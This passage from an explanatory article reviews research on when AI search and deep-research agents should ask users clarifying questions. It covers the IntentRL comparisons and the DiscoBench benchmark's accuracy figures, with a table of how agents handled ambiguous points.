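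Qwen's question step made its reports fit the user worse than if it had asked nothing, and the quality of their content also fell, from 6.71 to 5.29. The paper doesn't explain why, but the questions may have pushed users toward a narrower topic than they wanted. We can't assume that a few questions at the start will at worst waste a little time.

Luo and colleagues' scores don't support their further conclusion that more capable research agents benefit more from clarification. On DeepResearch Bench, OpenAI's agent scored lowest without questions and gained the most from IntentRL (8.2 points), while Tavily's scored highest and gained the least (2.7). OpenAI and Qwen update their products often, so the built-in steps may also have changed since the experiment.

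### Gaps that appear during the search

DiscoBench, the benchmark from *When Search Agents Should Ask*, tests how agents handle ambiguities that emerge during a search, which questions at the start would miss. Its 211 search tasks, mostly in Chinese, contain 463 of these ambiguities. For example, suppose a user asks who composed the music for the remake of a certain film. The agent easily identifies the film but then finds two remakes. It should ask which one the user means, and the simulated user will give a clue, such as the decade.

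The paper tested models from the first half of 2026 in one common framework, so its results don't describe any company's research product. With a neutral prompt that did not mention ambiguity, the most accurate model, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, answered 43 percent of the tasks correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 41 percent. Both asked about 0.8 questions per task, although the average task contained 2.2 ambiguities. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because an agent that goes wrong early may never reach the later ambiguities. When the designers removed the ambiguities, Gemini's accuracy rose to 81 percent.

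Adding a reminder to the prompt to watch for ambiguity raised the share of steps at which agents chose correctly between asking and continuing from 59 to 69 percent, averaged over ten models, though it may have also led to some unnecessary questions. The share of tasks answered correctly rose less, from 28.6 to 33.7 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 asked almost twice as many questions with the reminder but answered slightly fewer tasks correctly.

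The paper also sorted what agents did at ambiguous points and compared how often they got past them. These averages cover nine models:

| What the agent did | Got past the ambiguous point |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked | 93.4% |
| Guessed without much searching | 56.5% |
| Searched repeatedly, then guessed | 51.9% |

The figure for asking is high partly because the designers wrote each clue to settle the ambiguity. On the last two rows, the paper argues that agents that search repeatedly have often noticed several candidates but fail to turn that doubt into a question. This is plausible, but agents probably also search more on difficult steps, where they would succeed less often even if the searching did no harm. Either way, more searching could not reveal which film the user meant. A harness could prompt the agent to ask when several searches have left more than one candidate, but a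 user who has left for the night would need to have said beforehand what the agent should do.
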